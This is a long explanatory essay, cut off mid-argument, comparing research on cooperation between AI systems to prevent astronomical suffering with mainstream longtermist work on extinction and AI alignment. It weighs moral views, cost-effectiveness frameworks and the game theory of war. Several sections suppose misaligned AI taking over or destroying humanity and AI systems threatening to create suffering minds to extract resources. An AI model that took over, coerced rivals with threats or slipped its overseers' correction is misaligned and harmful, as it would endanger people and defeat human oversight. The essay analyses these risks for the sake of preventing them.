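# Prioritising research on AI cooperation to prevent extreme suffering, compared with mainstream longtermist priorities

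## The two priorities and the framework used to compare them

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else about those actions. Longtermists have few researchers and limited money, and they disagree about where the next researcher or dollar should go. Most would prioritise preventing human extinction or a future in which humans lose control to artificial intelligence (AI). A smaller group would prioritise preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. This group works mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity whose researchers believe that agents who deliberately cause suffering are among the largest sources of expected future suffering, where the size of each outcome is multiplied by its probability.

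The question is where to put the next unit of effort, not how to divide the whole budget. Someone could think extinction is the more serious problem and still think an extra dollar does more good elsewhere, because other donors already fund most of the obvious work on preventing extinction.

### S-risks and existential risks

An s-risk (short for suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, takes this to mean suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far, while CLR takes it to mean suffering that is large relative to expected future suffering.

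The two measures can give different answers. Suppose humanity settles a thousand planets and each ends up roughly like Earth today. Total suffering would then be about a thousand times what it is now, which looks like an s-risk by Baumann's measure. By CLR's measure, it may be insignificant if much worse futures account for most of the expected suffering. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours faces the same difficulty in its profile *S-risks*. It considers some future suffering very likely, and thinks there could be vastly more than Earth has seen simply because there may be many more individuals. But people often use "s-risk" for outcomes worse than extinction, which it guesses are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. An estimate of the probability of an s-risk is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it covers.

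An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The best-known recent account is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which describes risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord included a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a permanent dystopia. Although he refers to "humanity", he also meant to leave room for the value of animals, successor species and creatures elsewhere in the cosmos, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out.

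Even so, the definition depends on what counts as a loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the options and mostly used premature extinction as the benchmark, so that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad or worse. She noted that this benchmark only picks out very bad events if extinction is very bad, and that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think it is. They would probably still want to call a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe, but they would need a different benchmark to do so.

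S-risks and existential risks overlap, and neither category contains the other:

| Scenario | Existential catastrophe? | S-risk come true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic kills every human | Yes | No. Suffering never reaches a cosmic scale |
| A dictatorship keeps everyone on Earth in misery for good | Yes | Doubtful on one planet; yes if the regime settles space |
| A flourishing civilisation fills the galaxy, and one being in a hundred lives in constant misery | No | Yes |
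| An AI system destroys humanity, then runs vast numbers of suffering digital minds | Yes | Yes |
| Factory farming continues at its present size | No | No. It is terrible, but not astronomical |

The dictatorship example comes from 80,000 Hours. The verdict on factory farming follows *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), which requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's. The flourishing galaxy is harder to judge because preventing extinction makes that whole future more likely, including both the happy ninety-nine and the miserable one. Whether this is a good trade depends on moral weights.

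### Agential, incidental and natural s-risks

Baumann sorted s-risks by what would cause them. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause suffering, and those in charge either do not care or will not accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is a small-scale example. Larger versions might involve AI systems that learn through something like pain, simulated minds that a researcher creates to gain information, or violent entertainment with sentient characters. Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred of an outgroup or a wish for revenge, or to carry out a threat during an escalating conflict. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be suffering like that of wild animals occurring on many planets. Baumann worries least about these, since there is no sign of life elsewhere.

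The boundaries between these types are not fully settled. 80,000 Hours borrows all three but classes harm from indifference to other groups as agential, whereas Baumann treats indifference as characteristic of incidental harm. Baumann's classification is more useful here because the two types have different remedies.

Cooperation research studies how AI systems, and the people they act for, can avoid destructive conflict and reach agreements. CLR's version focuses on conflicts that could cause vast suffering, which produce agential s-risks. Such conflicts can involve threats, in which one party promises to bring about something the target badly wants to avoid. If the target cares about suffering, the threatener has a reason to threaten suffering, and with advanced technology the amount could be enormous. If the threatener has committed to carrying out its threats and the target has committed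 to never giving in, the suffering happens even though neither party wanted it for its own sake. A better method of bargaining could prevent this outcome.

Better cooperation does not help the animals in a factory farm, because they are not a party to any negotiation. The farm's owners could be on good terms with all their competitors and the animals would suffer just as much. Reducing incidental s-risks likewise requires concern for the victims, or rules that protect them.

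Cooperation research still only partly matches the agential type. A sadist with absolute power has no dispute that a bargaining method could resolve, which is one reason why the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* lists malevolent people in positions of power as a separate topic. Strategic competition might also cause incidental suffering. For example, Baumann imagines an AI system that runs many simulations of minds to predict what other agents will do.

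The agential share of the total risk is a matter of judgement. CLR believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest. Baumann left open how the risk is distributed, and warned that all the scenarios described so far might together make up a small fraction of it, because vivid examples tend to seem more representative than they are. If he is right, it is hard to judge the importance of conflict research from a list of scenarios.

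### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

A downside-focused view is a value system that in practice puts making very bad outcomes less likely ahead of making very good ones more likely. An upside-focused view in practice recommends securing a very good long-term future. Both terms describe the priorities that follow from a person's values and beliefs, and several quite different moral theories can support the same priorities.

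It helps to compare three possible futures. In the first, trillions of beings suffer across many star systems. In the second, life on Earth continues indefinitely much as it does today. In the third, flourishing lives fill the galaxies. Nearly everyone would rank the third best and the first worst, but people disagree about how much the futures differ in value. People with a downside-focused view think the large difference is between the first and the second, so they think effort is best spent preventing astronomical suffering. People with an upside-focused view think the large difference is between the second and the third.

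Many moral views can widen the lower gap. Examples are the views that creating extra happy beings has little value, however happy they are, that whoever is worst off should get strong priority, and that violations of rights matter more than suffering as such. Refuting negative utilitarianism, the theory that only the reduction of suffering counts, would not refute any of these views.

A downside-focused view is a practical conclusion that depends on factual beliefs as well as values, so new evidence about the future could overturn it. Suppose someone weighs happiness and suffering equally but believes that a flourishing future needs many things to go right, while a miserable one can come about in many ways. They may conclude that preventing the worst futures is more achievable, and so be downside-focused. Someone who counts suffering double might still be upside-focused if they thought good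 futures were much more probable and easier to bring about.

### What mainstream longtermists put first

Mainstream longtermists give top priority to reducing existential risks such as extinction and loss of control to AI. The classic statement of this view is Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom argues that if humanity survives and spreads, the number of future lives could be astronomically large, and an existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of their value. Even a very small reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe therefore has enormous expected value. He calculates that even if an estimate of how much life a mature civilisation could support has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by just 10⁻¹⁸ percentage points would do as much good in expectation as saving 10²⁰ people.

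From this he drew a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He claimed only that many theories of value support the argument. The argument multiplies a small probability by an astronomical loss, and the loss is not astronomical on a theory where extra happy lives add little value.

Ord's case rests on the same foundation. In *The Precipice*, he observed that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old and that Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years more; beyond Earth there might be trillions of years and billions of worlds. He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, the figure in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of ...* (2020). He put the risk from AI that does not share human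 aims at about one in ten, more than all other sources combined. Ord asked readers to treat such figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes at length. About four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he again included AI among the biggest risks, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

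This is why mainstream longtermists who work on AI mostly work on alignment and control. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want, and Ord rated powerful systems without this property as the greatest danger. The category of existential catastrophe covers some suffering, since it includes a locked-in dystopia, but it gives extreme suffering no special emphasis, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. The position of 80,000 Hours is fairly typical. It says that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it recommends this work only sometimes and knows of fewer good opportunities there than on its top problems.

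### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To compare problems as different as these, people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources, usually rate each problem on three factors. 80,000 Hours rewrote its version of the method so that the factors multiply exactly, with help from the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In words:

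*good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)*

Importance is how much better the world would be if a given share of the problem went away. 80,000 Hours expresses tractability as the percentage of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling might solve 10 to 100% of the problem where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in a field's resources from an extra dollar, which is large when the field has little money and tiny when it has a lot.

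An invented example shows how the terms fit together. Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $10 million on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 5% of it. A further $100,000 increases spending by 1%. If progress is even across the doubling, that money solves 0.05% of the problem, which is worth 0.5 units. If the world already spent $1 billion and the other terms were unchanged, the same $100,000 would increase spending by 0.01% and be worth 0.005 units. The money therefore does 100 times as much good when spent on the less crowded problem.

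People can easily count neglectedness twice, usually because they use "tractable" in its ordinary sense, where a given amount of money makes good progress on a problem. Progress per dollar already includes neglectedness, because early dollars tend to fund the easiest work. Suppose an analyst judges the $10 million field to be a hundred times more tractable because each dollar goes further there, then multiplies by a hundred again because the field is neglected. The analyst gets an advantage of ten thousand to one when it should be a hundred to one. Either definition of tractability is usable, but the per-dollar one should be multiplied only by importance.

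Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources it now receives, and f(R) the share of the problem those resources solve. The value of one more dollar is V × f′(R), where f′ is the slope of the curve. Multiplying and dividing by R gives V × [R × f′(R)] × (1/R), which is the three-factor formula. The formula is always true, but it is useful as a shortcut when the bracketed term stays roughly constant as R changes, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. One can then estimate tractability without considering the field's size. In a young field, the bracketed term may not stay constant. The first few researchers may achieve almost nothing until there are enough of them to check each other's work, so returns would rise with size for a while. The field's small size would then be little or no reason to expect large gains from the next dollar.

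Defining a problem narrowly can also make nearly anything look neglected. Helping one particular poor person whom no charity has reached is a "cause" with zero funding, so the formula gives it infinite neglectedness, though helping that person may be no more cost-effective than helping the next. An analyst would make a similar mistake by multiplying the importance of all s-risks by the neglectedness of research on conflict between AI systems. If neglectedness is based on the few people who study AI conflict, importance has to be based only on the suffering that AI conflict could cause.

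When 80,000 Hours estimates how neglected a problem is, it counts only resources that people spend with the intention of solving it, because counting accidental help proved impractical. Alignment researchers may well prevent some AI conflict without meaning to, but this rule excludes their salaries from the neglectedness term. Their effect therefore has to be included elsewhere, by treating the remaining problem as smaller or by assuming that doubling dedicated effort would solve less of it. Omitting the effect altogether would make conflict research look more valuable than it is.

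The three factors are unnecessary when someone can estimate directly how much good additional money would do. Bostrom's argument does this by setting a lower bound on the value of a tiny reduction in risk, without considering how many people already work on it. A direct estimate for vast suffering from AI conflict would be mostly guesswork, because there is no past case to measure. The factors at least divide the guess into parts that people can debate separately.

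### The Center on Long-Term Risk's case

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) have studied s-risks since 2013. They set out their programme on conflict in a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, where "transformative" means powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The agenda first appeared as a series of forum articles in December 2019, under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, and is now usually cited as CLR's 2020 agenda. It starts from the premise that strategic threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and that AI systems, or people with AI help, might one day make threats against altruistic values with far worse consequences. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* draws on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics,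 machine learning, decision theory and formal epistemology. Its questions include how AI developers could coordinate, how an AI system could make its commitments credible, and how today's learning algorithms behave when they interact. The researchers looked for questions that would also interest people with no special concern about s-risks.

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), later set out the case for this work under the three headings in an overview of CLR's multi-agent research. He argued that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important on downside-focused views, because conflict is among the most plausible routes to astronomical suffering. It also matters on other views, since conflict could cause extinction, make other existential risks worse, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. He suggested that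 the work may be more tractable than alignment, because avoiding the worst outcome should be easier than also getting everything else one wants. He also considered it neglected, since very little technical work outside CLR aimed to prevent the kinds of misalignment that lead to vast suffering, and relatively little addressed failures of cooperation between AI systems that do serve their own principals. Clifton called the tractability argument prima facie, gave counterarguments to it, and said that a thorough discussion of prioritisation was beyond the scope of the post.

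The post also assumes that catastrophic conflict involving AI systems is likely enough to deserve longtermists' concern, and Clifton acknowledges that some very smart people disagree. The importance term includes this probability, and a low enough estimate could shrink the term by any amount, so much of the case depends on it.

Clifton argues for tractability partly on the grounds that the goal is less demanding, but this does not establish how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve, which is what the formula requires. A modest goal can still be out of reach of every method anyone has tried. Clifton adds that people have explored the conflict angle very little, and infers that trying it would yield a lot of information. This is a fair reason for a first round of research, because a few years of work could show whether progress is possible. But neglectedness already accounts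 for how little work has been done, so anyone who turns his case into numbers would have to avoid counting it twice.

Clifton says which priority each factor favours, but not by how much. Because the framework multiplies three factors, this is not enough to produce a ranking. For example, if conflict research has a hundredth of the resources that alignment has, but doubling the effort solves a hundredth as large a share of the problem, then its advantage in neglectedness cancels alignment's advantage in tractability, and the ranking depends on importance alone.

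## How the weight given to suffering changes importance

If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, the choice between conflict research and alignment depends on importance, which depends partly on moral weights. Two people could agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree widely about the importance of preventing AI conflict, because one thinks a vast number of happy lives would make up for a great deal of misery and the other doesn't.

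### The route to a downside-focused view

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2021) works out what longtermists should do if their main concern is to prevent bad things. He imagines a 10% chance of an ordinary future, in which life on Earth continues as it is today, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, in which space settlement goes so wrong that astronomical numbers of beings suffer with little or no happiness. One project would turn the ordinary future into a paradise on Earth, and another would reduce the chance of the terrible future by one percentage point. If the terrible future contains a billion times as much suffering as the ordinary one, then in expectation the first project prevents a tenth of the ordinary future's suffering, and the second prevents ten million times the ordinary future's suffering.

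This calculation counts only suffering. Someone who also cares about creating happiness would want to add a third project, which makes a galaxy-wide paradise more likely, and it might beat both of the others. The example therefore shows what follows once extra happiness counts for relatively little. Besides priority for the worst off and special concern for violations of rights, Gloor lists several moral commitments that can lead there:

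- Tranquilism, on which a mind free of suffering and craving lacks nothing, so that adding pleasure to it is no improvement.
- Antifrustrationism, on which a frustrated preference is bad, but creating a new preference and satisfying it is no better than never creating it.
- Asymmetric person-affecting views, on which it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one.
- Ordinary consequentialism with a heavier weight on suffering.

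A person who cares only about people alive today could still be upside-focused if they thought those people had a realistic chance of extremely long and happy lives.

Gloor estimates that a view becomes clearly downside-focused when it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. With lower weights, whether a view is downside-focused depends on the details. The number is hard to interpret because happiness and suffering have no common unit, and because nobody has experienced the extremes being compared, which advanced technology might produce. People generally find their worst experiences stronger than their best. This might be an accident of evolution, since an animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, whereas no animal is tempted to give itself unlimited pain. Or it might reflect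 a real difference between happiness and suffering that technology could not remove.

A threshold this high makes sense only with a forecast of how much happiness effort can create compared with the suffering it can prevent. If a unit of effort can create a hundred times as much happiness as the suffering it can prevent, someone would have to weight suffering more than a hundred times as heavily as happiness before they preferred to prevent it. If it could create only half as much, someone who weighted the two equally would already be downside-focused.

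Gloor thinks a future with near-maximal happiness is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which settlers of space achieve much less. He would put the figure closer to 100 if he did not defer somewhat to optimists, and he would revise his estimate if, for example, many countries banned factory farming in the next few decades. But he considers futures of nearly unbroken misery very rare, and for readers who give happiness and suffering similar weight, he cites arguments that the future is probably good by their standards. A classical utilitarian, who counts equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, would not become downside-focused just by accepting his forecast.

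Some readers objected that the category is too broad to be useful. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness will agree with a classical utilitarian about almost everything, but much less often with someone who thinks only suffering matters. The objection is fair as a point about moral theories, but the label is still useful for choosing projects, since for the long-term future most of these theories recommend either a larger and better civilisation or fewer terrible outcomes. It is least useful on the question of extinction, where it matters a lot how much extra weight suffering gets.

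### Preventing pandemics and nuclear war

If humanity goes extinct, its descendants will never settle space and create suffering there. A surviving civilisation can raise expected suffering by spreading wild animals, sentient digital workers or the victims of its wars across many planets. It can also reduce expected suffering by relieving suffering that already exists or by occupying space that crueller settlers would otherwise take. Gloor thinks the ways of increasing suffering are more plausible, because the visible universe looks empty and so offers little suffering to relieve.

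However, pandemics and nuclear wars would usually leave survivors. Gloor estimates a roughly 80 to 93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space settlement, and a delay of centuries hardly matters on a cosmic timescale. Preventing the catastrophe therefore affects expected suffering in two ways. It makes settlement somewhat more likely, which is bad on a downside-focused view, and it means the settlers would come from today's civilisation instead of a rebuilt one.

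Assume that preventing the catastrophe guarantees that civilisation settles space, and that without prevention the probability of settlement is *q*. Let *r* be the expected suffering that today's civilisation would cause if it settled space, and *r′* the expected suffering that a rebuilt civilisation would cause if it did. Prevention reduces expected suffering when *q* × *r′* is greater than *r*. If *q* is between 0.80 and 0.93, the rebuilt civilisation only has to cause 8 to 25% more suffering than today's for prevention to meet this condition.

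Gloor suspects that a rebuilt civilisation would be worse, but tentatively concludes that this does not make up for the greater chance of settlement. He says he isn't confident, and his own figures give reason for doubt, since it is easy to imagine survivors of a nuclear war whose values or arms races make the later future 25% worse. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues the opposite, that even if the future would be worse than extinction, reducing the sources of extinction risk could still be good, because they also cause catastrophes that humanity survives in worse shape.

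Some projects only make recovery after a collapse more likely. These look worse to Gloor because they make settlement more likely in the circumstances where it may be most dangerous. But most real projects have other effects too. Emergency food stores, for example, might prevent a collapse or let survivors rebuild from a less desperate position.

Gloor denies that this justifies increasing extinction risk. He thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for suffering, and that people with different values do better by cooperating. He concludes that someone with a downside-focused view should usually leave work on reducing extinction risk to others and look for better opportunities.

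### Aligning AI, and the danger of a near miss

An AI system that destroyed humanity would probably settle space itself, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Extinction from misaligned AI would therefore not remove s-risks. A system indifferent to suffering might cause it incidentally on a vast scale, or fight rival systems. One that cared about suffering would accept slightly less efficient methods to avoid these results. That gives downside-focused people a strong reason to support alignment.

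People who give more weight to suffering also have a reason to worry about AI systems with almost human values. An AI system that maximises paperclips would create minds only when they are useful. A system with almost human values would probably create enormous numbers of them, because most of what humans value involves minds. If its designers got one detail wrong, the error could affect all of those minds. Gloor calls this a near miss. His example is a system told to make as many happy minds as possible, which misunderstands happiness and fills space with minds that are not happy and may be suffering.

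A near miss can also happen when the system does exactly what its creators want. They might hate some group, or settle on a definition of suffering too early and leave out digital minds as simple as insects. They might also give every person, including the few sadists, a huge share of the universe to use as they like.

Successful alignment can even make an AI system a target for threats. A competing system could threaten to cause suffering unless the one with human values gave up resources. The same threat would be useless against a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. This version of the worry is the closest to the subject of cooperation research, because the harm results from bargaining between two systems, one of which is working as intended.

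How much the worry should count depends on two numbers that Gloor does not estimate. Suppose alignment work makes thorough misalignment slightly less likely, and a share *e* of the probability taken from it shifts to disastrous near misses, each with *k* times the suffering of an ordinary misaligned future. If the rest shifts to futures with hardly any suffering, the work increases expected suffering only when *e* × *k* is greater than 1. If *e* is 1%, for example, a disastrous near miss would have to involve more than a hundred times as much suffering as ordinary misalignment. This could be true, since deliberate or systematic suffering might be far more intense than the incidental kind, but nobody has shown that it is. Gloor thinks the vast majority of flawed outcomes would involve no more suffering than a typical misaligned future.

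He judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they pay close attention. He favours corrigible systems, which let people correct them, because a mistake then need not be permanent. He would also like early systems to have limited effects on the world and not to attempt a complete specification of human values. He supports foundational work on bargaining, and considers AI policy that prevents arms races good from every perspective. So a downside-focused person need not oppose alignment work, the leading mainstream priority, though they would often choose different projects within it.

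### Is reducing extinction risk good in expectation?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the fullest mainstream answer to this pessimism about survival in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They considered whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it, mostly setting AI aside. A longtermist critique with a suffering-focused outlook later disputed most of their premises.

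Brauner and Grosse-Holz first extrapolated from today's world, with its mostly contented humans, miserable farmed animals and countless wild animals whose welfare is unclear. The result depended on how much weight small animals received. A settled universe had positive value when their model weighted animals by number of neurons, but negative value when it used the square root of that number, which gives insects far more weight. They concluded that extrapolation could not resolve the question.

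Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what future agents will want. Such agents might share the values that present people would hold after careful reflection, care about completely different things, or want exactly what those people would consider bad. Exact opposition seems unlikely because there are so many possible things to care about. Most people would like others to be happy if it required no sacrifice, and few have a general wish for others to suffer. A powerful civilisation is therefore likely to create happiness on purpose much more often than misery. They expect deliberate creation to matter a great deal, because minds designed for bliss or agony would feel far more per unit of resources than minds designed to do a job.

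The critique replies that terrible outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them. Nobody built factory farms to hurt animals, for example. Competition may also favour values that spread well, and a civilisation that colonises galaxies probably approves of spreading life whether or not those lives go well. Also, if a good future needs freedom, variety, friendship and much else in the right combination, most futures will lack something important, whereas intense pain is enough to make a future very bad. On this view, even people who give equal weight to happiness and suffering should be less optimistic about the future than Brauner and Grosse-Holz are.

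The argument from preferences is good evidence against a future full of sadists, but it does not rule out threats, which can cause suffering that nobody wants for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge in a footnote that blackmail could lead indifferent agents to create minds designed to suffer. They expect this to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone involved. CLR's research agenda starts from the possibility that capable agents will sometimes fail to cooperate anyway.

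A popular argument for survival is that our descendants will know more and can always decide not to settle space. Both sides consider this weak. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a made-up example in which the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent agents or to good ones, and in which reflection is equally likely to favour a suffering-focused view or a balanced one:

| Value of settling space | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
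| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide against it |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75 without the option to hold back and −1.25 with it. The option removes the small loss under good agents but not the −100 under indifferent agents, because they would not use it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then point out that if humans died out, another species could evolve on Earth or aliens could arrive, and these successors would probably share fewer of our values. This should matter most to pessimists about humanity. Suppose human settlement of space would be bad, and that if humans died out, someone else would settle the same space with probability *p* and be *x* times as bad. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. With a 10% chance of replacement, the others would have to be more than ten times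 as bad as humans. The threshold is higher still because they would arrive millions of years later and reach a smaller region. Nobody has evidence about the morals of aliens, so this premise gives little support to either side.

Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists. On Earth this is mainly the suffering of wild animals, which would continue after human extinction. But humans might also spread wildlife beyond Earth. The critique supposes a one in a million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife or simulations of it. In expectation, this would add as much suffering as humans could remove by ending all wild animal suffering on Earth. For suffering elsewhere in the universe, the original estimate assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on helping as on harming. The critique puts this ratio at 10 at most. Both figures are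 guesses, and this change alone reverses the result, so the conclusion is not robust.

The last premise is about side effects. Work to prevent extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes and often promotes peace. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of avoiding these catastrophes is about half that of avoiding extinction. The critique largely accepts that coordination is good, but argues that people who want it should fund it directly. It adds that longtermists who concentrate on extinction tend to choose the risks most likely to kill everyone, which often aren't the ones most likely to destabilise a surviving world.

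The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that targeted work on extinction probably looks unexciting or neutral from the most sceptical moral view they could construct. Their critic opposes deliberately raising extinction risk and argues only that other work is better. Showing that survival is good in expectation would not be enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the weight extinction risk deserves against other priorities may depend on exactly how good survival is. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, argues that putting extinction first assumes a highly positive future, and that longtermists who doubt this should move some resources to quality risks, its term for risks to how well future beings live.

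### The moral objections, and the replies to them

Many mainstream longtermists also reject strong suffering-focused ethics because of its implications. If only suffering counts, then painlessly destroying all life would be good. If happiness counts but can never outweigh any suffering, then a galaxy of wonderful lives is not worth one pinprick. Most people find these conclusions absurd and treat them as reasons to reject the theories.

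Weaker theories avoid the pinprick objection. One option is a threshold, so that happiness can outweigh headaches but not torture. The objection to this is that a long series of pains, each very slightly milder than the one before, can start above the threshold and end below it. Somewhere in the series, one person's pain must then be worse than any number of people feeling an almost identical pain. Defenders of thresholds reply that the same step-by-step reasoning, applied to gambles, leads people to swap a near-certain good life for a minute chance of something astronomically better. If it is reasonable to reject that reasoning about gambles, it may also be reasonable to reject it about pains.

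Suffering-focused writers have their own counterexample, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which compares two worlds. In the first, everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers. The second has an even larger population in constant agony, plus an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better once that last group is large enough. Giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not solve this, because a weight of 100 only means the last group must be 100 times larger. Avoiding the conclusion requires a stronger view, such as a threshold, which faces the earlier objection.

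Intuitions about such cases may not be reliable. People are bad at imagining large numbers, so they might underrate the happiness of trillions. But we would expect evolution to produce creatures that think life is worth its pains, whether or not it is, and a preference for the status quo makes the end of humanity seem worse than humanity never having existed. Because these biases point in both directions, they do little to settle whether people give suffering too much weight or too little.

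Another mainstream reply is that extinction would be terrible even if creating happy people has no value. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that extinction would cut short the lives of all 7.6 billion people alive at the time of writing, so even a fairly small reduction in the risk could be very cost-effective. Someone with an asymmetric view can accept this and still put s-risks first, because a bad future could have far more than 7.6 billion victims, and the view does count their suffering.

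Uncertainty about ethics does not clearly favour the mainstream. Some argue that it does, because a theory that sees astronomical value in happy lives will dominate any average across theories, even at low credence. But a theory that adds up suffering across an astronomical population also has stakes that grow without limit. Instead of averaging, Gloor prefers to imagine a parliament in which each plausible theory gets votes in proportion to its credibility. Such a parliament would probably fund work to make AI safer, and would avoid projects that one side considers harmful unless the other gained a lot from them.

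The objections are strongest against the absolute theories, which the case for conflict research doesn't depend on. That case requires giving extreme suffering enough weight to offset whatever other work achieves, and how much is enough depends on probabilities and tractability as well as ethics. Surveys can provide some evidence of what the public and experts think about weights and probabilities.

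### Conflict and the quality of the future for upside-focused people

People with upside-focused views have their own reasons to prevent AI conflict. Clifton's overview named three of them: war could cause extinction, worsen other existential risks, or waste resources that would have gone to something valuable. Recent mainstream work provides a simple way to compare these on one scale.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) opened a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation, on what longtermists should do besides avoiding catastrophe. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that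 *S* is 0.75 and *F* is 0.2, on a scale where 1 is an excellent future. The expected value is then 0.15. Making survival certain would add 0.05, while making the surviving future excellent would add 0.60, twelve times as much.

MacAskill argues that Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the less tractable one, and that work on the two has roughly comparable priority. In the invented example, Flourishing's advantage in scale would disappear if doubling the effort on it solved only a twelfth as large a share of the problem as doubling the effort on the other. The Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists discuss their priorities, held a themed week on the series in April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*).

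AI conflict can reduce both *S* and *F*. A war reduces *S* if it kills everyone or leaves the survivors racing to build dangerous systems. A war that civilisation survives could still reduce *F*. If rival powers permanently spent half their resources on weapons, and value were proportional to the resources left over, *F* would fall by half. If they spent 1%, it would fall by 1%, and an upside-focused person would probably have more urgent concerns. For a downside-focused person, the importance of the conflict would depend on how the 1% was used, because carrying out threats against minds designed to suffer might take very few resources and still be the worst thing in that future.

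In this model, a small increase in *S*, the probability of survival, changes the expected value of the future by *F* times that increase, so improving the odds of survival is always good if *F* is positive. The two camps disagree when one weights suffering so heavily that *F* is negative, because improving those odds then makes the expected future worse and raising *F* is the only safe way to help.

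Mainstream and downside-focused longtermists also disagree about whether extinction and AI takeover are similarly bad. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failing to survive as anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, and MacAskill describes both extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as futures of roughly zero value. Downside-focused people can see these outcomes as extremely different, because extinction might leave an empty universe while a takeover might fill it with suffering. *Better Futures* shifts mainstream attention from whether civilisation survives to how well it goes, which makes more room for research on cooperation. But its stated aim is a truly great future, and someone could pursue that for years without working on the conflicts that worry CLR most.

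## Game theory on why capable agents may still fight

The case for preventing AI conflict assumes that powerful AI systems would sometimes fight. This isn't obvious, because fighting destroys things that both sides want, and a highly intelligent system should notice this. If AI systems become good enough at avoiding fights that neither side wants, the problem CLR works on will mostly disappear without its research, and that research will matter little even to people who give great weight to suffering.

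### Why fighting is a puzzle

Political scientists face the same puzzle about human wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars keep happening although both sides lose something by fighting. Even if a state attacks because it expects to gain more than it loses, we still need to explain why the two sides can't agree on the likely result and avoid fighting.

Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing a resource worth 1. If they fight, each wins everything with probability 0.5, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting reduces the two sides' payoffs by *c*A and *c*B, the acceptable splits give A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of this range is *c*A + *c*B, so a more destructive war leaves more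 room for a deal. The range exists even when the sides are unequal in strength. If A would win with probability 0.8 in this example, both sides would still prefer any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war.

The model assumes that the resource is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling, but these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Suppose the two sides are fighting over a throne, which only one prince can occupy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that they could draw lots with the same odds as a war. An even chance of the throne is worth 0.5 to each side without the losses of war, and 0.4 with them. Even a side that likes gambling would prefer drawing lots to fighting, because it could take the same gamble without the destruction. However, the loser might ignore the result and fight anyway.

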